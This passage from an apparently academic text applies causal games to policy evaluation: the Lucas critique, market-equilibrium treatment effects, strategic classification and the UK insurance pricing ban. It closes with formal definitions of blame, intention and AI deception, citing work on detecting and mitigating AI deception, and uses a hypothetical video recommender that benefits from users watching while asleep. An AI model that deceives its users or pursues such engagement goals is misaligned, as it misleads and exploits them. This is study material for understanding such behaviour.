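Here β measures how strongly firms respond to a rise in their own price relative to other prices, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If β = 2 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 1, as in the example. If a new policy triples σ², the slope falls to 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. An inflation surprise of 4 would then raise output by only 2, so the economist's equation would also be wrong for surprises.

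### The example as a causal game

In a causal game, the central bank's decision determines inflation and the firms' decision determines output. The bank's decision rule is to keep inflation around 2, and the firms' rule is to produce the normal amount plus inflation minus 2. In the mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the bank's rule to the firms' rule.

A single surprise is a post-policy intervention that sets inflation to 6 without changing the firms' rule, so output rises by 4. The announcement is a pre-policy intervention on the bank's rule. Firms respond by subtracting 6 instead of 2, so output doesn't rise. If the bank adopts the new rule secretly, output rises by 4 at first, and later output depends on how soon firms notice.

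The economist's slope of 1 is a true causal effect, and an experiment with random inflation surprises would confirm it. Her mistake is using the effect of a post-policy intervention, which she estimated correctly, to predict the effect of a pre-policy one. The arrow between the two rules in the graph shows where she goes wrong. The graph also shows which relations should still hold under the new policy, because their mechanisms don't depend on the bank's rule. One example is how much a factory can produce with a given workforce.

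The graph doesn't include the firms' new decision rule. To get the answer 0, we had to assume that firms know the new policy, believe in it and expect its average. Suppose instead that firms ignore announcements and each year move their expectation halfway towards the latest inflation rate. The same announcement would then raise output by 4 in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and so on, for a total approaching 8. Like the firm that hires out of habit, these firms have a rule that doesn't depend on the bank's. We might not be able to tell this from data collected when inflation stayed close to 2.

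Macroeconomists have usually filled the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the model's own predictions. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* presents an early method for imposing this assumption on existing models and applies it to different constant rates of money growth.

### Do people notice a change of policy?

Some policy changes are too small or too brief for people to recognise as a new rule. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, studied such changes in a model where the central bank switches at random between low and high money growth. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Leeper and Zha separate the direct effect of extra money growth, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, from the further effect of changes in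 those beliefs. The table gives both effects on output after four years, in units of the normal variation in the direct effect.

| Extra money growth each month | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 4 years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 1/3 of a standard deviation for 4 years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 standard deviations for 4 months, then none | 0.22 | −0.17 |
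| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 4 years, with more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The first and third rows have the same total extra money growth. When the extra growth is small and steady, the public's confidence that the low-growth regime is in force drops from 98% to 4%, and this change in beliefs eliminates the gain in output. When it comes all at once, people briefly believe that the regime has changed but soon return to their old view. A small, lasting change can therefore make an old equation less reliable than a large, short one would.

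Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effect stays well below two standard deviations. They find that many of the interventions the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that an ordinary model can predict their effects. The test can flag a problem where there is none, as it would in the last row, where the direct effect is large but the two regimes are so alike that beliefs hardly matter. It can also miss a problem if people already doubt that the current regime will last.

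They also report a more basic objection, raised by Christopher Sims, Thomas Cooley and others. In Lucas's examples, people treat each rule as permanent until a new one replaces it. But if rules can change, sensible people allow for it. Suppose firms had always seen a one-in-ten chance that inflation would jump from 2 to 6. They would have expected 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, and output would have been 0.4 below normal in every year when inflation was 2. People would then have already planned for a possible change of rule, so the modeller should include it as a chance variable or as another player's decision.

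People may take time to work out what has happened, even after a large change. Schorfheide (2003) estimated a model of the United States in which people learn about the monetary regime by Bayes' rule, and compared it with a version in which they know the regime at once. Overall, the data favoured the version with full knowledge, although the learning version better explained the fall in inflation in the early 1980s. Slow learning is consistent with Lucas, who wrote that people would discover an unannounced policy only gradually. The old equations may therefore hold for a while, and predicting how long requires a theory of learning.

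### Are the deep parameters stable?

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters, which describe tastes and technology and should stay the same when policy changes. In these forward-looking models, what people do today depends on what they expect tomorrow. The older, backward-looking models used only past values of inflation, output and interest rates. If Lucas was right, the parameters of the older models should have shifted when US monetary policy changed, while those of the newer models should have stayed the same.

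Estrella and Fuhrer tested this on US data from 1966 to 1997 in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), a later version of which was published as *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003). They looked for breaks in 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began a drive against inflation, and in 1982 and 1987. For each model, they fitted one equation for inflation and one for output, first with separate parameters before and after a break and then with the same parameters throughout. If separate parameters fit much better, the equations probably changed at the break.

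The results were the opposite of what one would expect from the critique. In the 1999 version, the p-values for the backward-looking model were between 0.19 and 0.66, so the observed difference in fit could easily be due to chance. For the simplest forward-looking model, they were all below one in ten million. A forward-looking model with persistent shocks did better, but its p-values were still between 0.0015 and 0.049.

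The simplest model was rejected entirely because the constants in its equations shifted. The slopes showed no clear change, but the equations fitted the data so badly that such a change would have been hard to detect. In the inflation example, the Lucas critique shows up as a shift in the constant, from −2 to −6. A forward-looking equation is supposed to prevent this shift by including expected inflation as a separate term.

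The backward-looking model didn't pass every test. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they found one in 1983 with a p-value of 0.019. They also point out that a model that remained stable through the policy changes of that period might not remain stable through a larger one.

Their findings are stronger evidence against particular forward-looking models than against Lucas's premises. If a model misdescribes what people want or how they form expectations, its parameters will shift when policy does, even if economists call them deep. Actual tastes and technology can also change, and Lucas mentions technology as a source of drift unrelated to policy. Economists therefore need to test whether an equation still holds after a given policy change, whatever theory it comes from.

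### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, accept that people respond to a new rule, but show that data from the old rule can be enough to predict that response under two conditions. First, people must care only about the interest rates they face now and expect later, not about whether those rates come from a rule or a one-off decision. Second, effects must be linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effect.

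Under these conditions, a researcher can imitate a new rule by combining surprises that occurred under the old one. Some of these surprises change current interest rates, while others are news about future rates. The following example uses invented numbers for an oil shock whose effects last two years.

| | Rates, year 1 | Rates, year 2 | Output, year 1 | Output, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +2 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
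| Surprise rise in year 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| News in year 1 of a rise in year 2 | 0 | +1 | −1/2 | −1 |

If the bank had been known to keep rates steady after oil shocks, output would have changed by −3 + 2 + 1/2 = −1/2 in the first year and by −2 + 1 = −1 in the second. These figures come from subtracting the second row twice and the third row once, which cancels the rise in rates.

An older method, which Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, would replace the pre-policy intervention with a series of post-policy ones, a new surprise each year. Rates would again stay level, but people in the first year would still expect them to rise in the second. The method therefore gives −1 for output in the first year and omits the 1/2 that comes from knowing the rule.

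The full method needs evidence on news about interest rates at every future date, far more than researchers have. McKay and Wolf used two well-known series of US monetary surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and chose the combination that came closest to each new rule. They asked how the economy would have responded to a technology shock that reduces investment if the Federal Reserve had followed one of five other rules. The approximation was fairly accurate for four of them, including a rule that aims to stabilise output, but poor for the fifth, a fixed interest rate. Under the rule that best met a goal of stable output and stable average inflation, the economy would have behaved much as it did.

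The method doesn't solve equilibrium selection. If a new rule allows several equilibria, as a fixed interest rate often does, the method finds one of them but gives no reason to expect that one over the others. It also doesn't cover Lucas's own example. McKay and Wolf say their results are unlikely to apply to a change in the inflation target, such as a move from 2 to 6 percent. They also exclude models in which people have to infer what policy is doing from incomplete information, as Lucas's firms do because they see only their own prices.

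*Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026), a follow-up, narrows the claim further. It finds that the surprises on record mostly concern short-lived changes in interest rates, including the series that the earlier paper had used for more gradual ones. Researchers still need a model of how people behave to study lasting changes, so Caravello and colleagues use the data for short-lived changes and a model only to extend the results to lasting ones.

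They try this on three questions. The first is whether better policy could have made the US economy steadier since the war, and the second is how the 2008 recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero. For both, the data alone give nearly the same answers as the data and a model together. The third is what the Federal Reserve could have done when inflation took off in 2021. This answer depends heavily on how firms in the model form expectations when they set prices, and only slightly on whether the model distinguishes between households with different incomes and savings. In standard models, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation at once by promising to change its policy later, with little or no loss of output in the short run. In models where firms give little weight to the distant future, the promise would have been ineffective. Both kinds of model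 fit the evidence on short-lived changes equally well, so we can't use that evidence to tell which is right about the promise.

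## Estimating effects on agents who adapt

So far the payoffs in the job-market game have been given, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them or estimate people's responses directly. According to the Lucas critique, records of past behaviour may not be enough to do this. How much she can learn depends on whether her data come from an undisturbed market, an experiment on some of its members, or a rule change that applies to all of them.

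### Working back from choices to payoffs

If an airline flies between two cities, it presumably expects to make a profit there, given which rivals fly the same route. An economist who observes enough routes can infer the airlines' profits from these choices. This becomes difficult when the game has several equilibria, because the same profits can then lead to different choices on different routes. One older solution was to assume an order of entry, for example that the most profitable airline always moves first. *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Federico Ciliberto and Elie Tamer, 2009) showed how to avoid this assumption, though the result may then be a range of answers instead of one.

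An example shows where the range comes from. Airlines A and B can each serve many routes. The profit an airline earns from flying a route alone is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across routes, independently for the two airlines. If both fly the route, A's profit falls by a and B's by b. The airlines know all this, but the economist has to estimate a and b. In her records, both airlines fly 1/4 of the routes, A alone flies 1/2, and B alone flies 1/4.

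Both airlines fly a route if each would still make a profit with the other there, so

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1/4

On a share (1 − a)b of the routes, A can bear competition and B can't, so A flies alone. On a share ab, neither can bear it. These contested routes have two equilibria, one with A alone and one with B alone (leaving aside equilibria in which the airlines randomise). If B gets every contested route, A flies alone on (1 − a)b of all routes. If A gets every one, the share is (1 − a)b + ab = b. The observed 1/2 must lie between these limits:

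(1 − a)b ≤ 1/2 ≤ b

Together, the two conditions allow any a from 1/4 to 1/2, with b falling from 2/3 to 1/2 as a rises. More routes of the same kind would not narrow this range, which comes from not knowing who gets the contested routes. Economists call this partial identification. If the economist assumed that a coin toss decides who gets each contested route, she would get a = 0.36 and b = 0.61, but the data contain no evidence for or against that assumption.

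Suppose a government offers airlines a subsidy of 1/4 for each route they serve. The economist solves the new game for every pair (a, b) in the range. The share of routes with both airlines rises from 25% to between 56% and 58%, while the share that A serves alone falls from 50% to between 19% and 42%. The same range of payoffs can therefore give a much more precise estimate of one effect of a policy than of another.

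Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2001 data on US airline routes. They found that large airlines such as American and Delta affect their rivals' profits differently from Southwest and the low-cost carriers, and that an airline lowers its rivals' profits more when it has a larger presence at the airport. They then used the model to predict the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that mostly limited flights from Love Field, the smaller Dallas airport, to Texas and nearby states. In their model the law lowers the profit from the routes it covers. They removed this effect and solved the entry game again, which makes the repeal a pre-policy intervention on the payoff functions. They predicted that airlines would serve more routes from Love Field. The limits ended in October 2014 and Southwest began long-distance flights at once, which was easy to predict without a model.

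The bounds account only for uncertainty about how an equilibrium is selected when there are several. Ciliberto and Tamer still assume that airlines know one another's profits and play a Nash equilibrium, and they specify in advance how profits depend on a route's characteristics. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the true effect may lie outside the bounds.

### Treating a few people and treating everyone

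An experiment can replace some of these assumptions, but a standard trial answers a narrower question than it seems to. Suppose that each household in a village buys 12 − p eggs a week at price p, or 3 more if it has received a cash grant. Farmers supply p/2 eggs per household. The price settles where demand equals supply:

| Households with a grant | Price | Eggs eaten with a grant | Eggs eaten without |
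|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | 4 |
| Half, chosen at random | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 5 | – |

In a trial that gives grants to half the households, those with a grant eat 3 more eggs than those without. But giving everyone a grant raises consumption by only 1 egg, from 4 to 5. The trial overstates the benefit because the grants push up the price, so the comparison group eats one egg fewer than it would have with no trial. A much smaller trial would leave the price at 8 and the comparison group unharmed, but the measured gain would still be 3. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* sets out this problem in terms of supply and demand. It also finds that the effect on treated people in a trial is only part of what they would experience if the whole market were treated.

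Something like this happened in the Philippines. *General Equilibrium Effects of Targeted Cash Transfers* reports that a cash programme improved children's nutrition in recipient households but raised local food prices. Stunting (low height for age) rose by eleven percentage points among young children in other households, which also used formal health care less. The price changes persisted more than two and a half years after the programme began. The Center for Global Development points out that 65% of households were eligible in the median village, and that the price effects appear only in villages with at least that share. A well-known Kenyan study found little effect on prices, but the programme there seems to have reached a much smaller share of households.

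One remedy is to treat whole villages and compare them with untreated ones. This works if people trade only within their own village. On an online marketplace, where anyone can trade with anyone, there may be no separate groups to compare. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) show how to use an experiment inside a single market to estimate the effect of treating everyone.

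They split the effect into two parts. The direct effect is what treatment does to a person's own outcome at given prices. A standard trial estimates this correctly, and in the village it is 3. The indirect effect is what treating one person does to everyone else's outcomes, added up. If people affect one another only through prices, then in a large market with one good it equals

−(effect of price on outcome) × (effect of treatment on excess demand) / (effect of price on excess demand)

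Excess demand is demand minus supply. In the village, the grant raises it by 3 at any price. Each increase of 1 in the price lowers consumption by 1 and raises supply by 1/2, so excess demand falls by 3/2. The price therefore has to rise by 3 ÷ (3/2) = 2 to offset the grants, which lowers each household's consumption by 2 eggs. The sum of the two effects is 3 − 2 = 1, as in the table.

A trial that randomises only the grants can't measure the two price effects. Munro and colleagues add a second experiment, in which each participant faces a price randomly set slightly above or below the market price. An online platform could do this by varying its fees. If buyers who pay 0.10 more buy 0.10 fewer eggs, and farmers who receive 0.10 more supply 0.05 more, the analyst can calculate the price effects from these responses. The price changes average zero, so they barely affect the market price. They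 have to be smaller in larger markets, but if they shrink too quickly, their effects can't be distinguished from noise. Even when the size is right, the estimate of the indirect effect is less precise than that of the direct effect.

The *Supplemental Appendix for Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, which accompanies the version published in 2025, describes a simulation of the market for eggs in a remote Philippine village, with numbers chosen to match the data on the cash programme. The outcome of interest in the simulation is also children's health.

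The sum of the direct and indirect effects is the effect of treating slightly more people. It equals the effect of treating everyone in the village example only because all the relations there are linear. Munro and colleagues also assume that only one set of prices balances supply and demand. Small price changes show how a market responds near its present equilibrium, but not whether a large programme would move it to another. Ciliberto and Tamer allow for several equilibria, but they have to specify the payoffs, whereas Munro and colleagues leave individual behaviour almost unrestricted.

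Some decisions don't require estimates of the price effects. For example, a planner may want to choose who receives a treatment while keeping prices at their trial levels. She needs only the direct effects on each group's outcome and excess demand, which a standard trial provides. Munro and colleagues tried this on data from a Mexican cash-transfer experiment. Their rule gave significantly higher estimated farm income than treating households at random, with the same average land use.

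*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) studies markets that run on a known procedure, such as the allocation of school places. The analyst can rerun the procedure on reweighted data from one market. The method covers procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Honest applicants then have no reason to change their reports when other people's reports change, so the analyst can reuse the old reports in the rerun. When Munro applied the method, the spillovers reduced the estimated effect of giving people information.

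### Rewarding real improvement

People can also respond to the rule a decision-maker uses to assess them. In the earlier homework example, an extra unit of homework is associated with an exam score 0.75 higher but raises the score by only 0.4. Suppose a college sees only applicants' homework records and admits applicants by their predicted exam scores. It predicts a score 0.75 higher for each extra unit, and its predictions are good as long as pupils don't know about the rule.

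Once they do, each pupil does an extra unit. The college expects scores to rise by 0.75, but they rise by only 0.4. If the pupils copy the extra unit from a friend, scores don't rise at all. Computer scientists call the study of such problems strategic classification. Much of the early work treated every response as gaming, like the copying, and tried to design rules that resist it. Later work also looked for rules that encourage real improvement, like the extra study.

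John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing such rules requires solving a causal inference problem. Their proof shows that a method for designing these rules could also be used to identify causes. Suppose that, in existing records, people with a certain certificate are usually skilled. The course may teach the skill, or skilled people may be more likely to take the course. Rewarding the certificate makes people more skilled in the first case and only produces more certificates in the second, but the records are the same in both. A method that could always determine whether the reward would raise skill would therefore also reveal whether the course causes the skill or the skill leads people to take the course. No method can determine that from the records alone, so a designer needs an experiment or causal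 knowledge from another source.

A decision-maker can still keep its predictions accurate without causal knowledge. Once its predictions go wrong, the college can refit its formula to the new pupils. If all of them do one extra unit, the refitted formula still adds 0.75 per unit but subtracts 0.35 from every prediction, which makes the predictions right again. But the college can't tell from the formula whether extra homework is worth encouraging.

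The surprise contains that information. When the college began to reward homework, average homework rose by 1 and average scores rose by 0.4, so the estimated causal effect of homework on scores is 0.4 per unit. Keegan Harris and colleagues developed this idea in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2022), which treats changes in a decision rule as natural experiments on the people it assesses. The method works only if the new rule affects scores solely through the recorded behaviour and nothing else changes at the same time. If students responded by copying homework, the estimate would be 0, which is the correct effect of rewarding homework records but not of studying. To estimate the effects of several kinds of behaviour, the college would have to vary its rule in at least as many ways.

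When the college has a fixed number of places, applicants also affect one another's outcomes, as in the village market. If every applicant does more homework, the college has to raise its cut-off, and an applicant who changes nothing may lose her place. Munro and colleagues cite work by Sahoo and Wager (2022) on settings where people change what a planner sees and a limited budget makes their outcomes depend on one another.

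### A ban on charging renewing customers more

British home insurers used to charge new customers little and then raise the price at each renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, proposed to stop this by banning insurers from charging renewing customers more. It expected three results:

- Fewer customers would switch insurer.
- Customers who switched would pay more, and those who renewed would pay less.
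- Customers would be better off on average.

Hammond and colleagues express these as queries in the two-insurer causal game used earlier to illustrate a prior over equilibria. A policy costs an insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. As before, the first insurer has 60% of the customers, switching insurers costs £38, and only 72% of customers would ever switch. The insurers set their prices at the same time, in whole pounds, and then the customer chooses.

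The ban is a pre-policy intervention, because insurers know of it before they set their prices. It stops them from basing prices on who a customer's current insurer is, and so removes the arrows from the current insurer to the two prices. Hammond and colleagues find that without the ban, each insurer charges £206 to new customers and £244 to its own, while with the ban, the first insurer charges £288 and the second charges £250. In their model, the ban reduces switching and makes switchers pay more, as the regulator expected, but it also makes renewing customers pay more and leaves customers about £29 worse off on average. They attribute this to the large number of people who never switch, which makes high prices more profitable than competing for new customers.

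But these prices are not an equilibrium. At £288 and £250 the gap is exactly £38, so the first insurer's willing switchers are indifferent between staying and switching. Whichever they choose, one insurer would want to change its price. The figures below are profits per customer in the market.

| First insurer's willing switchers | Who gains, and how | Profit now | Profit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
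| Stay | Second insurer charges £249 and wins them | 0.4 × 44 = 17.6 | 0.832 × 43 = 35.8 |
| Switch | First insurer charges £287 and keeps them | 0.168 × 82 = 13.8 | 0.6 × 81 = 48.6 |

Letting only some of them switch would not satisfy both insurers. The second would be content with £250 only if at least 96% switched, and the first with £288 only if at most 2% did.

No pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium under the ban. If the prices are less than £38 apart, nobody switches, and the cheaper insurer (or either, if they charge the same) can add a pound without losing anyone. This continues until both charge £296. But then the second insurer gains by dropping to £257, which wins the first one's willing switchers and raises its profit from 0.4 × 90 = 36 to 0.832 × 51 = 42.4. If the prices are more than £38 apart, the more expensive insurer keeps only the customers who never switch, and it would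 earn more by cutting its price to less than £38 above the other's. If the prices are exactly £38 apart, the more expensive insurer wants to cut its price if more than a few customers switch, and the cheaper one wants to raise its price if only a few do.

Hammond and colleagues assume that agents don't randomise, but an equilibrium after the ban would require insurers to choose their prices at random, so the set of answers after the ban is empty. Three of their four outcomes without the ban aren't equilibria either. An insurer that loses its willing switchers by charging £244 earns 0.28 × 38 = 10.6 per present customer, but it could keep all its customers and earn 37 from each by charging £243. Only the outcome in which nobody switches is an equilibrium, so the model doesn't support the reported fall in average switching from 36% to 21.6%.

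They also consider combining the ban with free switching. They report that both insurers would then charge £224 and customers would be £20 better off than before. These prices fail the same test. If customers stay put at equal prices, the first insurer earns 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 at £224, but at £223 it would win every willing switcher and earn at least 0.888 × 17 = 15.1.

The case still usefully shows how to turn a regulator's expectations into precise queries that specify which mechanism the policy changes, who knows about the change, and which quantities to compare across which equilibria. It is not evidence about the size of the effect, or even its direction.

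### What the real ban did

The ban took effect in January 2022 for both home and car insurance. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, published by the FCA in 2025, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues sampled roughly one in ten customers from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering 2019 to early 2024. The table compares their averages for home insurance with the prices in the model.

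| Home insurance | Model, no ban | Model, ban | Measured 2019–21 | Measured 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers pay | £206 | £250 | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Existing customers pay | £244 | £250 or £288 | £272.02 | £271.53 |

New customers did pay more, by about £46. Existing customers paid almost the same as before, while prices in general were rising fast and insurers' expected cost of claims on a home policy rose by 49%. The gap between the two groups fell from £95 to £49. The remaining gap doesn't prove that insurers are breaking the rule, because existing customers may have different homes or may have chosen more expensive policies. The share of home customers who left their insurer fell from 26% in 2020 to 25% in 2022, with a rise among recent customers and a fall among long-standing ones.

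None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ban, since inflation and the pandemic also affected prices. The ban applied to all insurers, so Chan and colleagues had no unaffected insurers to use as a comparison. They instead grouped policies by how steeply the insurer's margin had risen with each year a customer stayed, and compared the groups. The steeper the rise, the more a group's pricing had to change in 2022, and groups with no rise hardly had to change. Before the ban, average prices in more and less exposed groups had moved in parallel.

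The ban lowered motor insurance prices by an estimated £6.63 per policy, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years that would save customers about £1.6 billion, compared with the £2.5 billion the regulator had predicted. The ban had no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. The effect may have been too small for the method to detect, or there may have been none, perhaps because a few large insurers dominate the home market and face less competition.

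This design has the same weakness as the egg trial, because the less exposed insurers compete with the more exposed ones. Suppose the ban leads insurers with steep renewal prices to cut their average price by £10, and the others cut theirs by £4 to stay competitive. The comparison then shows a fall of £6, although every insurer's average price fell by at least £4. If the others instead raise their prices by £4, because rivals have stopped making cheap offers to new customers, the comparison shows a fall of £14. The estimate leaves out any effect the ban had equally on all insurers, and we can't work out the size of that effect from the data.

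The real policy also differed from the modelled one. Insurers may still charge renewing customers less than new ones. New rules that took effect on the same day as the ban also made it easier to stop a policy from renewing automatically, and so easier to switch. Together, the ban and these rules were closer to Hammond and colleagues' second policy than to their first. The ban should reduce switching by giving customers less reason to leave, while the new rules should increase it, which may be why total switching hardly changed.

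Insurers can also respond in ways the model doesn't include. Chan and colleagues describe two that could get round the ban. An insurer can run several brands, price one low until it has attracted enough customers, raise the price for all those customers, and start again with the next brand. Or it can relabel its existing policy as "silver" or "gold" and attract new customers with a cheaper "bronze" one. The number of basic car policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the ban. Household costs were rising at the same time, though, and some of the growth may reflect demand for cheaper cover, so the regulator has to judge case by case whether an insurer is avoiding the rule.

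## Blame, intention, deception and manipulation

A regulator who suspects an insurer of evading a pricing ban has to ask what the insurer was trying to do, as well as what happened to prices. Structural causal games provide much of what she needs, and researchers have used them to define blame, intention, deception and manipulation.

### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure an agent's blame for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare what the agent did with something else it could have done:

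blame = (increase in the outcome's probability) × (S − extra cost of the alternative) / S

The first factor is 0 if the alternative would have made the outcome at least as likely. The extra cost is how much less the agent would have got from the alternative, or 0 if it would have got no less. The modeller chooses S, which must be larger than the cost of any action. The larger S is, the less the extra cost reduces the agent's blame. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blame is the highest value that any of them gives.

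Hammond and colleagues apply this to their warehouse robots. Robot one breaks something with probability 1/3 if it moves quickly and never if it moves slowly. Robot two patrols only after a quick move, so robot one's expected payoff is 2 at either speed. Because moving slowly would not have lowered its expected payoff, robot one's blame for a breakage is 1/3.

The blame is 1/3 whether or not anything breaks, because the formula uses only the probabilities at the time of the decision. Whether robot one's speed caused a particular breakage is a separate question about what happened afterwards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the probabilities needn't be the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may honestly think it's safe, but we should judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read the warnings.

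Blame is also specific to an outcome. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would not save the first five but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. A bystander who does nothing has no blame for the first five deaths. If pulling the lever is costless, his blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### When another agent leaves no good alternative

Robot two's policy affects robot one's blame, although the risk from moving quickly is always 1/3. The table uses S = 4.

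| Robot two's policy | Robot one's payoff if quick | Robot one's payoff if slow | Robot one's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only after a quick move | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Always patrols | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Never patrols | 4 | 2 | 1/6 |

If robot two never patrols, robot one's only best response is to move quickly, and its blame falls by half. The other half doesn't pass to robot two. A patrol comes after any breakage, so robot two's action can't change the chance of breakage.

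To blame robot two for robot one's speed, we would have to compare robot two's decision rules instead of its actions, and let robot one respond. If robot one had known that robot two would patrol only after quick moves, it would have been indifferent between the two speeds, and the probability of a breakage could have been anything from 0 to 1/3. Robot two would have lost nothing by following this rule. Its blame for never patrolling is therefore between 0 and 1/3, depending on which equilibrium the robots would have played.

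An agent may also have no better choice because the harm would happen anyway. In a case based on one by Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black is watching and would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he hadn't. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith's death was equally likely whether or not Jones used the poison, so Jones has no blame for it, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and think it seems wrong mainly because nobody could be certain that Black would succeed, and any chance of failure gives Jones some blame.

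Their formula has more trouble with groups. If each of many fishermen has good reason to think the others will overfish, he can't save the stock by holding back. Each has little or no blame for its collapse, while the group, treated as a single agent, has blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members, but suggest starting from an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern. That measure gives a person responsibility 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have to change their choices before hers became decisive. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

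### Dividing an effect among several agents

An action often affects the outcome mainly through what other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide such an effect. In one of its simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

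To find how much of this effect comes from later decisions, Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the original choice at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI then act as they would have after the other choice. This alone raises the probability of success by about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 0.446 comes from the different treatment's effect on the patient's condition.

The split depends on the order of the two steps. Suppose a drug cures a patient only if a nurse adjusts the dose, and she does so only if the patient gets the drug. Her adjustment has no effect without the drug, so this method attributes the whole cure to the patient's condition. If we changed the drug first and the nurse's action second, we would attribute the whole cure to the nurse.

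Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part among them. Each agent's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could be allowed to respond. Suppose the probability of success rises by 0.1 if only the AI responds, by 0.2 if only the clinician does, and by 0.4 if both do. The AI contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The clinician's share is 0.25.

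As with other counterfactuals, data alone don't generally determine these figures. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), which introduced the measure of effects through chosen agents, shows that the data do determine them under an added assumption called noise monotonicity. This assumption resembles the earlier one that a firm compares one random number per applicant with a cut-off.

An agent's share of an effect doesn't measure how much it is to blame. The AI might have a large share just because it would have responded sensibly to a healthier patient. The method also keeps everyone's policies fixed, so it leaves out how the AI's advice might change if the clinician were known to override it often.

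### Intended results and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* starts from a simple test of intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, losing the garage is worth −4, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire gives him 6. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him nothing, so he would still start the fire. The loss of the car is therefore a side effect that he doesn't intend.

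People often act for more than one reason. Suppose Alice gives to charity at a cost of 1, and values helping people and impressing her friends at 2 each. Giving is worth 3 to her. If her friends were going to be impressed anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so she would still give. She would keep the money only if both outcomes were guaranteed either way. The full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good, and the agent intends everything in that set. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't care about it, so it isn't in the set.

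The same test shows that robot two doesn't intend to get in robot one's way when it patrols after a quick move. Patrolling gives it 5 and not patrolling gives it 4, and this would still be true if robot one were obstructed anyway. Robot two does intend to keep things in repair, because if everything were certain to end up in good repair anyway, it would get 6 by staying put.

Whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on the modeller's choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, she intends the collision but not the death, because only the collision stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for both, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model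 is appropriate if she can't imagine the person surviving the collision.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also requires an intended outcome to be the best one that the agent thinks its action could lead to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* criticises this condition with the example of a video recommender that gets a higher payoff when people watch. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make that happen. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when she is asleep. The newer definition counts only outcomes that the agent's decision causes, according to the agent's model of the situation, so under it the recommender intends her to watch only when she is awake.

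### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used intention to define deception in structural causal games in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definition. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if three things are true:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
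3. The signaller doesn't believe it.

The first condition excludes false beliefs that are mere side effects, and the third excludes honest mistakes.

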